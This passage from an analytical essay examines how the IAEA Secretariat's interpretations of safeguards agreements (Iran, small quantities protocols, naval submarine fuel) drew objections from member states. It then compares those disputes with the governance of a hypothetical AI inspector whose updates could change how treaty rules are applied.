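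Iran's mission in Vienna rejected this in a September 2026 note, also published on Tabnak, citing the records of the committee that negotiated INFCIRC/153 and adding that the agreement has no provisions for wartime. Yet Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that his country had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" and that the attacks had made it impossible to carry them out, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

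Grossi's phrase "under any circumstances" is probably too broad. The law of treaties lets a party suspend a treaty, under strict conditions, if the destruction of something indispensable makes the treaty temporarily impossible to perform. But this would excuse Iran only from what the strikes prevented. It may be too dangerous to take an inspector into a bombed plant, but Iran can still provide drawings of the plant. A government at war may fear that its enemies will obtain the drawings. Paragraph 8 of the model agreement partly addresses this by letting a state ask inspectors to examine sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending it to Vienna.

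### Countries without inspections

The Secretariat could interpret "as early as possible" more strictly because the phrase was vague, but it could not do the same with the original small quantities protocol, which explicitly suspends initial reports and verification.

The protocol was for countries with almost nothing to inspect. A state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a facility and its holdings elsewhere were below certain limits, such as 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 1 kg of plutonium. Ten tonnes of natural uranium is a significant quantity, and without an initial report the agency had to rely on the state's word that it had less.

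In September 2005 the Board stopped offering the protocol to states that had or planned a nuclear facility, and adopted a revised text for the others. The revised text restores the requirement for an initial report and the agency's right to inspect. It also requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one, as modified Code 3.1 does. Many states kept the old text for years. In September 2020 Grossi wrote to the 31 that still had it, warning that it was becoming harder to draw conclusions about them.

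For 2024 the Secretariat stopped drawing those conclusions. In a footnote to its 2025 report, the IAEA cited the limits of the old text and the time since the Board's decision.

The limits of the text are a good reason for the change, because inspectors with no inventory and no right to visit can base a finding of peaceful use on little more than trade records, satellite images and the absence of any sign of a problem. But those limits were no tighter than in 2023, so they don't explain it. Nor does the passage of time, since the protocol provided no less information in its twentieth year than in its first. The change makes more sense as a deadline, because governments had had nearly 20 years to accept the Board's text and the Secretariat had apparently lost patience.

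A government with the old protocol could object that it has done everything its agreement requires, and that in 2005 the Board authorised the Director General to offer a new text, not to stop drawing conclusions about states that declined it. This is a fair complaint about the timing, especially since the Secretariat does not seem to have asked the Board for a new decision. But no state has a right to a favourable finding that the agency cannot support. A safeguards agreement entitles the state to hear what the agency has concluded, and the agency may not have reached any conclusion.

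Withholding the conclusion puts pressure on a state even though its obligations stay the same. The annual statement no longer reports that the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and a supplier may ask why if the state later wants to buy a reactor. South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines suggests how much governments value the agency's assurances. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* says a foreign ministry official in Seoul warned that the United States would not trust South Korea with nuclear material if its talks with the agency went badly. To get a conclusion again, a state with the old protocol has to exchange letters with the Director General, submit an initial report and accept the possibility of inspections. This is not much work for a country with no reactor and a few small sources.

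The numbers are consistent with this pressure having worked but do not prove it. In June 2025 the IAEA counted 13 states with the old text and six that had given it up during the previous year, which implies 19 in June 2024. The number had fallen by about three a year between September 2020 and June 2024, so the pace roughly doubled around the time the Secretariat changed its position. But Saudi Arabia, the most important of the six, had announced in 2023 that it would give up its protocol, and it was building a research reactor. The Secretariat was also consulting governments and visiting some to help with the paperwork.

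A missing conclusion can also be unfair to a state that has done nothing wrong. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the agency also could not draw a conclusion about Iran's unverified material for 2025. Iran had refused access that its agreement required, while a state with the old protocol does not have to give such access. Anyone who checks only whether a conclusion exists could confuse the two cases. The Secretariat should therefore always give the reason, as it did in its footnote.

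### Nuclear fuel in submarines

The NPT forbids most of its parties to have nuclear weapons, but not nuclear-powered warships. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, a state that wants to use safeguarded material for a permitted military purpose, such as naval propulsion, must promise not to make nuclear explosives with it and confirm that it has not already promised to use the material only peacefully. The state then makes an arrangement with the agency under which normal safeguards stop while the material is in military use and resume when it returns to peaceful use. The state keeps the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The agency's agreement to the arrangement covers matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, and may not involve approving the military activity or learning its secrets.

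No state had concluded such an arrangement by November 2026. Australia is seeking one under the corresponding Article 14 of its own agreement. It formed the AUKUS partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States in 2021 and plans to operate eight nuclear-powered submarines, whose highly enriched fuel will arrive in welded power units. Russia's ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, has put the total amount of fuel at several tonnes, and one tonne of uranium-235 is 40 significant quantities.

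Grossi reported to the Board on the project in September 2022 and June 2023 and has continued to do so. The UK summarised his position in *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2024). He considers that the agency has the experience to write the arrangement and that the Board has already given him the authority he needs. He also says the agency will still be able to meet its technical objectives in Australia. Once the text is ready, he will send it to the Board for "appropriate action".

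Grossi appears to want more checks than paragraph 14 requires. In March 2023 he told reporters that inspectors would have to check the fuel "before it goes in the water, and when it comes back" (Borger, *IAEA to inspect future nuclear-powered submarines built in Australia*). The paragraph requires reports on the material, but it does not clearly give inspectors access to a reactor between deployments. Grossi also said that without a watertight system "we would never agree", although the paragraph requires the agency to agree as promptly as possible and limits what its agreement can cover. Australia wants a strict arrangement, so it has had no reason to contest his position, but a later applicant might.

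According to the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2024), China's ambassador, Li Song, told the General Conference in September 2023 that the AUKUS partners and the Secretariat must not decide alone whether and how Article 14 applies. He called the AUKUS project the first transfer of a naval reactor and weapons-grade material from nuclear-weapon states to a state without nuclear weapons, and warned that any arrangement would set a precedent. He also said that every important change to safeguards had come from a consensus process led by member states.

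At the same meeting, Venezuela wanted the Board to interpret Article 14. Ulyanov said that the project "clearly fell outside the scope" of the article and that the Board's only appropriate action would be to approve or reject the arrangement. South Africa accepted that the NPT's drafters had anticipated naval reactors and not prohibited them, but wanted member states to agree on principles that would apply to every applicant.

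Russia's argument about scope is weak. Paragraph 14 sets no limit on enrichment and makes no exception for imported fuel. Its reference to a promise of peaceful use suggests that the drafters had imports in mind, because suppliers usually ask for such promises. China's account of the history is also selective. Governments did negotiate INFCIRC/153 and the Additional Protocol at length, but the Secretariat extended the State-level concept to more than a hundred countries after the Board had only taken note of it. China is right about precedent, though, because the next government will ask for whatever the Secretariat accepts from Australia.

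The AUKUS governments reply that paragraph 14 exists for this purpose and that any member may negotiate with the Secretariat in confidence. *AUKUS partners’ statement to the IAEA Board of Governors, 15 September 2023* (2023) cited an exchange of letters between Australia and the Director General in support of this procedure. Ian Biggs, speaking for all three at the General Conference, said that the material would stay under agency oversight and that Australia did not want to impose a template. Japan supported them, arguing that adding steps to an agreed procedure would undermine the Secretariat's work. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the three governments called claims that the Board would be bypassed "categorically false".

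They are right that the Board will see the arrangement, but it is still unclear whether the Board can reject it. "Appropriate action" could mean approving the text, rejecting it or only taking note of it. Paragraph 14 does not resolve this, because it requires an arrangement with "the Agency" without mentioning the Board or the Director General. Since the Director General works under the Board's control, the Board could presumably tell him not to conclude the arrangement. Members would do better to agree on what "appropriate action" means before the text arrives, because afterwards each government is likely to choose the meaning that suits its view of Australia.

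Critics have also proposed a special committee or a working group of experts. Mayhew, in *Naval nuclear propulsion and IAEA safeguards*, expects a committee to run into the same problems as Committee 25, a Board committee on strengthening safeguards that achieved little before it closed in 2007. He adds that an arrangement for Australia might have little in common with one for a country in different circumstances. He is probably right that governments would struggle to write a full model text. It should be easier to write a short list of minimum conditions, such as requiring inspectors to measure the fuel before the state installs it and after the state removes it. Such a list would meet much of South Africa's concern.

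Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine too, but its talks with the agency have been much less contentious. Argentina and ABACC, the inspection agency that the two countries share, are also parties to Brazil's safeguards agreement. InDepthNews notes that Brazil is negotiating under Article 13 of that agreement rather than a clause copied from paragraph 14. Article 13 mentions submarines and provides for "special procedures" instead of lifting safeguards, so it leaves the Secretariat less to interpret. But Brazil has no Additional Protocol, so inspectors have fewer ways to look for a hidden plant that could process diverted fuel.

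Li told the General Conference that the lack of controversy over Brazil's programme proved that it was fundamentally different from Australia's. The programmes do differ, in that Brazil's is national and no nuclear-weapon state is giving it weapons-grade fuel. That could justify stricter checks in Australia. It does not explain why the Secretariat may negotiate in confidence with Brazil but not with Australia, because the Secretariat's authority to negotiate does not depend on where the fuel comes from.

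China raised its objection again in November 2026, this time over South Korea. Li told the Board that all member states should help decide how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate safeguards. South Korea plans to make the fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, so China can no longer base its objection on weapons-grade material.

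The talks with Australia were still going on in June 2026, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). They covered how to account for material at the new facilities and how to inspect the site. Inspectors had already made complementary access visits and collected environmental samples in connection with the programme, using their rights under Australia's existing agreements.

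### How unusual the State-level dispute was

The table sets the three cases beside the State-level concept.

| | Did the reading widen or narrow inspection? | Did the Board act first? | Could the affected state refuse? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Code 3.1 | Widened it: inspectors learn of a plant years earlier | Yes, in 1992 | Yes, until it accepted; not afterwards, in the Secretariat's view | Iran does not apply it; the Secretariat considers Iran bound |
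| Original small quantities protocol | Neither: the agency claims to know less | It adopted the new text in 2005, but apparently did not decide to withhold conclusions | Yes, at the cost of the annual conclusion | The Secretariat draws no conclusion for states that keep the old text |
| Naval reactors | The clause narrows it; the Secretariat wants to keep more checks than the text requires | It approved Australia's agreement; it has not yet seen an arrangement | Yes, but it then cannot take the fuel out of normal safeguards | Talks with Australia, Brazil and South Korea |
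| State-level concept | It moved effort between sites; the reported total changed little | No; it took note in 2013 and 2014, after the Secretariat had begun | Not the plan itself, only practical arrangements for work in the field | In use in well over a hundred states |

The Secretariat often has to interpret its agreements, and governments often object. The State-level dispute was unusual in how little consent the Secretariat needed. Each state had to accept modified Code 3.1 separately, even after the Board had endorsed it. Australia asked for its own arrangement. The Secretariat withheld conclusions from states with the old protocol without asking anyone, but it sent them no extra inspectors. Under the State-level concept, it can change how often inspectors visit a country, within the limits of the safeguards agreement, without asking the Board or that country. Russia was right that the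 concept had less formal consent behind it than modified Code 3.1.

Governments have tended to be consistent about who should decide. Russia wanted the Board to control both the State-level concept and the submarine arrangement, while Australia and the United States defended the Secretariat's authority in both cases. Their positions also match their interests, since Australia needs the arrangement and Russia opposes the alliance behind it. Iran's position has been less clear. At the 2023 meeting, its delegate insisted that safeguards agreements allow states without nuclear weapons to have naval reactors, and in the same speech said that the principles of non-proliferation "should not be open to interpretation".

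Formal consent would have given the State-level concept a firmer legal basis, but it would not have guaranteed cooperation. The Board endorsed modified Code 3.1 and Iran accepted it in writing, but the agency still does not have the plans of the Isfahan plant.

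## How the same problem would arise with an AI inspector

If several governments used an AI system to check one another's nuclear plants or data centres, they would have to write its rules in general terms and let somebody update it. An update could change what the rules meant in practice. Political scientists have long studied the human version of this problem as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out.

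### Why members cannot fully check an expert body

*Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back. Governments have good reasons to delegate inspection, since few have enough specialists to inspect the whole world and none would welcome inspectors from a rival. The risk is that the agent does too little work or moves policy towards its own preferences. Supervision reduces this risk but takes money and effort.

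Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion from autonomy. A principal grants discretion by setting a goal and leaving the steps to the agent. Autonomy is how far the agent can still act independently once the principal's controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results.

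In these terms, Russia was complaining about the Secretariat's autonomy, because the Board of Governors could not check the staff's work against plans it never saw. The Board would have needed a second team of analysts to supervise the staff fully, and showing it the plans would have revealed them to the inspected states that sit on the Board.

Barnett and Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) argued that this theory misses part of the problem because it must assume in advance what an organisation wants. An organisation can gain power without seeking it if others rely on its expertise to classify things. Their example is the UN refugee agency, whose working definition of a refugee affects what happens to thousands of people. The Secretariat does something similar when it decides that a path to a weapon is plausible or that a report is credible.

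Barnett and Finnemore add that such power depends on "the appearance of depoliticization", because people defer to an organisation that seems only to apply technical rules. Brown (2012) argued in *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* that repeated delegation had turned the IAEA from a "super-power pawn" into an authority in its own right. An AI inspector could seem even more neutral, because it has no nationality and its scores look like measurements. Alvira (2025) proposed in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* that stressing technical uses of AI, such as support for safeguards, could make diplomatic discussion of AI less political. That may help the talks, but Barnett and Finnemore's argument suggests that governments should examine a tool more closely when everyone calls it technical.

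This is not a reason for members to hold an inspector to a fixed routine. Barnett and Finnemore also warn that organisations can follow their own rules at the expense of their mission, and the IAEA missed Iraq's weapons programme while following its established practices. An AI inspector that nobody is allowed to update would fail in the same way once a state learned what the inspector could not detect.

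### What inspectors already use

The IAEA already uses AI to help its staff find and rank open-source information and review surveillance footage, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts. But the summary says AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The workshop's advice included considering smaller, more transparent models for some tasks and building internal tests for satellite image analysis. Grossi has also said that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right", as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

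The IAEA justifies this work by its mandate under safeguards agreements to "take full account of technological developments". The phrase easily covers software that sorts camera images, and could arguably cover software that drafts conclusions. The line between the two is therefore the Secretariat's own policy, which a later Director General could change without amending any agreement.

The European Commission's inspectors, who apply Euratom safeguards, are introducing a tool that shows how much sorting can matter. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by IAEA staff, describes how the tool combines a general image model with a small yes-or-no classifier. A separate model is trained for each camera and area of interest. Inspectors label some of the images as examples,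 and the software learns from those labels which activities are relevant.

In six months of footage from one installation, the tool can cut the number of events needing close manual review from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre, which developed the tool, says that it still spots everything that matters and that inspectors keep full control over the outcome.

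That control is strongest over the 11 events the inspectors examine closely. Anything the tool missed would be among the other 689, and the centre gives no figure for missed events. Spot checks would help, but not much if misses are rare. If one of the 689 were important, a reviewer who examined 69 of them at random would have a one in ten chance of finding it. The long testing that the centre describes therefore matters more than the promise of human control.

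### Proposals for inspecting AI

No international body yet inspects AI developers. Accascina (*UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, 2026) points out that no multilateral organisation has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and cites the IAEA as a precedent. In 2023, António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA but said that "only member states can create it" (TRT World, *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*).

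Interest in an international body to oversee AI grew in 2026. Norway and Finland proposed an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI systems reached certain levels of capability (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). In October, about 400 scientists called for a body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* noted that governments had not settled who would have the power to enforce any rules.

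Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the organisation that polices Wall Street brokers. AI companies would fund it, and most of its board members would be independent experts. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes his proposal that companies submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Passing the tests could become compulsory in the US market once the protocol "is shown to be effective and robust". The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation were serious enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Whoever decided whether the protocol worked, or whether the situation was serious enough, would have considerable power without any change to the rules.

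*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that is much more explicit about who may change the rules. The treaty would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². A technical body would keep the list of training methods allowed above the lower limit, and could "elaborate" and modify what counts as dangerous AI work. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

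This would give the technical staff more open authority over the treaty's meaning than the IAEA Secretariat has ever claimed. It would also give two governments tighter control over the staff than any IAEA member has over the Secretariat, whose decisions no single government can veto. A country outside the council could use the treaty's dispute process but could not block a change. Brazil or Egypt would probably have found this arrangement worse than the one they objected to in 2014.

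Scher and colleagues want flexibility because a fixed computing limit would weaken over time. Suppose better training methods halve the computation needed to produce a given model each year. After three years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes eight times as many operations today. A narrow definition of AI could also encourage developers to invent methods that fall outside it.

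In their treaty, inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips. Its members would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to help tell whether someone is running an existing model or training a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise expected physical inspections to make up for technical methods that were not yet feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which drew on 18 expert interviews, found that researchers had not yet examined many implementation questions in detail.

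A chip mechanism that sorted permitted from prohibited work would do part of an inspector's job. A more capable AI inspector might read a company's code and training records and tell other governments only whether it had found a violation. Rivals might prefer this to human inspectors, who could remember the secrets they saw. But they would depend on a verdict without being able to see the evidence for it, and on whoever updated the system.

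### How an update can change a rule's meaning

An AI inspector would involve the same decisions that the IAEA Secretariat makes, in a different form.

| Decision at the IAEA | Counterpart in an AI inspector | A change that leaves the treaty alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: what to detect in a state | Written specification | Staff add an example of a suspicious activity |
| Method: path analysis and inspection targets | Model version | A supplier replaces the underlying model |
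| Admissible evidence: safeguards-relevant information | Data sources | Staff add images or files from another government |
| Conclusion: whether there is a safeguards concern | Reporting threshold | Staff lower the score at which the system flags a site |

Replacing the model can change judgments of compliance even if the specification stays the same. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which five AI models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules, adapted from the principles that the company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent.

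One dissenter out of five was enough to count as disagreement, so these figures make the models look further apart than they often were. The researchers also used entropy, a measure of how evenly the verdicts split:

disagreement = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of models that gave each verdict. A unanimous panel scores 0, a four-to-one split 0.72, and a three-to-two split 0.97.

Inspection rules would usually be more precise than a rule about humanity's benefit, although safeguards agreements also contain vague phrases such as "as early as possible". The experiment compared five models together, including two generations each of Qwen and Gemma, so the headline figures do not show how much one routine upgrade would change. They do show that giving models the same wording does little to ensure that they reach the same result.

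He and colleagues then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or following its purpose. This generally made the verdicts more consistent on the five rules with the most disagreement, though the best method varied by rule. An inspectorate could write such a method into the specification, but it would still have to choose the method, and that choice could decide a dispute like the one between Rockwood and Joyner before any case arose.

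Retraining can change how an AI inspector applies a rule even when the specification and supplier stay the same. Suppose a classifier monitors camera footage of a spent fuel pond under the rule "flag relevant activity". One inspector labels a crane movement as relevant only when the crane is carrying something. Her successor labels every crane movement as relevant, and the staff retrain the classifier on his examples. It now flags the movements of empty cranes too. Nobody has decided to reinterpret "relevant", and the person who approved the update may not know that the word is being applied differently.

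The effect on an inspected state can be large. Suppose an AI inspector monitors 100 sites, one of which is in violation, under the rule "follow up indications". The old version detects 90 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of innocent sites. The new one detects 95 per cent but raises false alarms at 10 per cent. On average,

old version: 1 × 0.90 + 99 × 0.05 = about 5.9 flagged sites;

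new version: 1 × 0.95 + 99 × 0.10 = about 10.9 flagged sites.

The rule is the same, but the number of visits rises by 85 per cent, and the chance that a flagged site is in violation falls from about 15 per cent to 9 per cent. The five additional visits raise the expected number of detected violations by only 0.05, or one for every 100 additional visits.

That trade-off could be well worth accepting if the violation is a hidden reprocessing plant, but not if it is a form filed late. Engineers can measure the two error rates, but they can't settle how many visits to innocent sites are justified to detect one violation. Governments would want a say in that decision, but the system's operator could still truthfully repeat the IAEA's 2014 assurance that states had no new obligations.

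The totals could also hide unequal treatment. If the training data contained few buildings like those in one country, most of the new false alarms might occur there. The average across 100 sites would not show this, and that country's government would reasonably suspect someone had singled it out.

### Controls on updates

Members could control updates in several ways, all of which have at least a rough IAEA counterpart.

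| Control | IAEA counterpart | Main cost | How it could freeze the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered versions with a record of each change | Code 3.1 and modified Code 3.1 | Record-keeping; details may help a cheat | Members treat every entry as a reason for delay |
| Tests on a fixed set of agreed cases | The model undeclared facility | Agreeing on cases and keeping some secret | A better model fails because the cases are out of date |
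| Member approval above a stated size of change | Board approval of changes to the additional protocol's technical lists | Delay and political bargaining | A government with a veto blocks every large update |
| Reasons for the inspected party | Requests for clarification | Staff time; risk to sources | Staff avoid accurate methods that they cannot explain |
| Appeal | Consultations, a Board hearing and arbitration | Independent reviewers with access to the system | A state appeals every flag to put off visits |
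| Expiry dates | Annual reconsideration of the broader conclusion | Repeated reviews | Members cannot agree on renewal |

Numbering versions is the obvious first step, because it takes little effort and the other controls depend on it. A change to the model, the labels or the threshold should count as a new version.

Tests on agreed cases would have caught the illustrative update, but they would show its drawbacks more clearly than its benefits. With 1,000 innocent cases, false alarms would rise from about 50 to 100. Inspectors know of few hidden nuclear plants, so the set of real violations would be small. With 20 violations, detections would rise from about 18 to 19, which could easily be chance. Governments would also find it easiest to agree on the clear cases, but most disputes over interpretation concern unclear ones. The IAEA's consistency project of 2019 to 2024 is encouraging because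 experts from rival countries agreed on technical assumptions.

A rule requiring members to approve large changes needs a good definition of "large". Suppose members must approve any update that raises the expected number of visits by more than 25 per cent. The staff could reach the same 85 per cent increase without a vote through five updates of about 13 per cent each. Members should therefore measure every update against the last version they approved, both for each country and in total.

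They should also avoid giving any single government a veto. Article 16 of the model additional protocol is a better precedent. It lets the Board amend the protocol's lists of nuclear activities and equipment on the advice of an expert group, and the changes take effect four months later without each state's consent. Having such a procedure does not guarantee that anyone will use it. More than twenty years after the Board approved the lists, the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2019) was still discussing how to update them.

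A workable compromise would let an update take effect after a fixed period unless a majority rejected it. Staff could install an urgent update at once, but it would expire after, say, 90 days unless the members confirmed it. The inspector should then return to the last approved version instead of shutting down, because otherwise a deadlock like the one at the IAEA's 2026 General Conference could end inspections.

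Reasons are harder to provide, because methods for explaining how an AI model works internally do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with a detector that experts built for a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked the same from outside, but only one was banned, and the detector told them apart by their neutron signatures. With an AI inspector, an inspected state should receive the evidence, for example an image of a particular container on a particular day, and the rule it may have broken, so that its government can respond without understanding the model.

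A state should be able to appeal an ordinary visit only afterwards, because delaying inspectors with an appeal would give it time to remove evidence. Allowing an appeal beforehand is more reasonable for a formal finding of a violation. The reviewers should be able to examine the original evidence themselves, since running the same model again would only repeat its mistake.

### Where the comparison fails

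A major advantage of software over a human inspectorate is that members can keep an old version, with its data and settings, and run it on a new case to see whether an update changed the result. Critics of the State-level concept had no such baseline in 2014. Members could also run the old and new versions side by side for six months before switching.

Giving every state a copy of the AI inspector would be a mistake, though, because a government planning a violation could try thousands of ways of hiding it until one escaped detection. State-level approaches carry a similar risk, but the risk is greater with a system that a state can test in secret. A laboratory the members trusted could hold the copies and run the comparisons for them.

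An AI inspector would be worse than a human one at explaining its judgements. A diplomat can question an IAEA country officer about a judgement and notice when the answers are inconsistent. An AI model can also produce an explanation, but that explanation may not describe the process that led to its judgement.

An error in a shared AI model could also affect every country where the model was used. Suppose any method of analysis has a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that hides one type of diversion. If ten IAEA groups chose their methods independently, it would be almost impossible for all ten to have the flaw. If ten countries were inspected using the same AI model, there would be a 2 per cent chance that the flaw affected inspections in all ten. Using one model everywhere would remove some of the inconsistency between groups that worried the IAEA's critics, but members should still introduce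 each update at a few sites first.

The supplier could cause a simultaneous failure too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Biometric Update reported that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. An inspectorate that relied on them would have lost its AI inspector in every country at once. To prevent this, members would need their own copy of the model and the right to keep running it. A company may be reluctant to grant that for its most advanced system.
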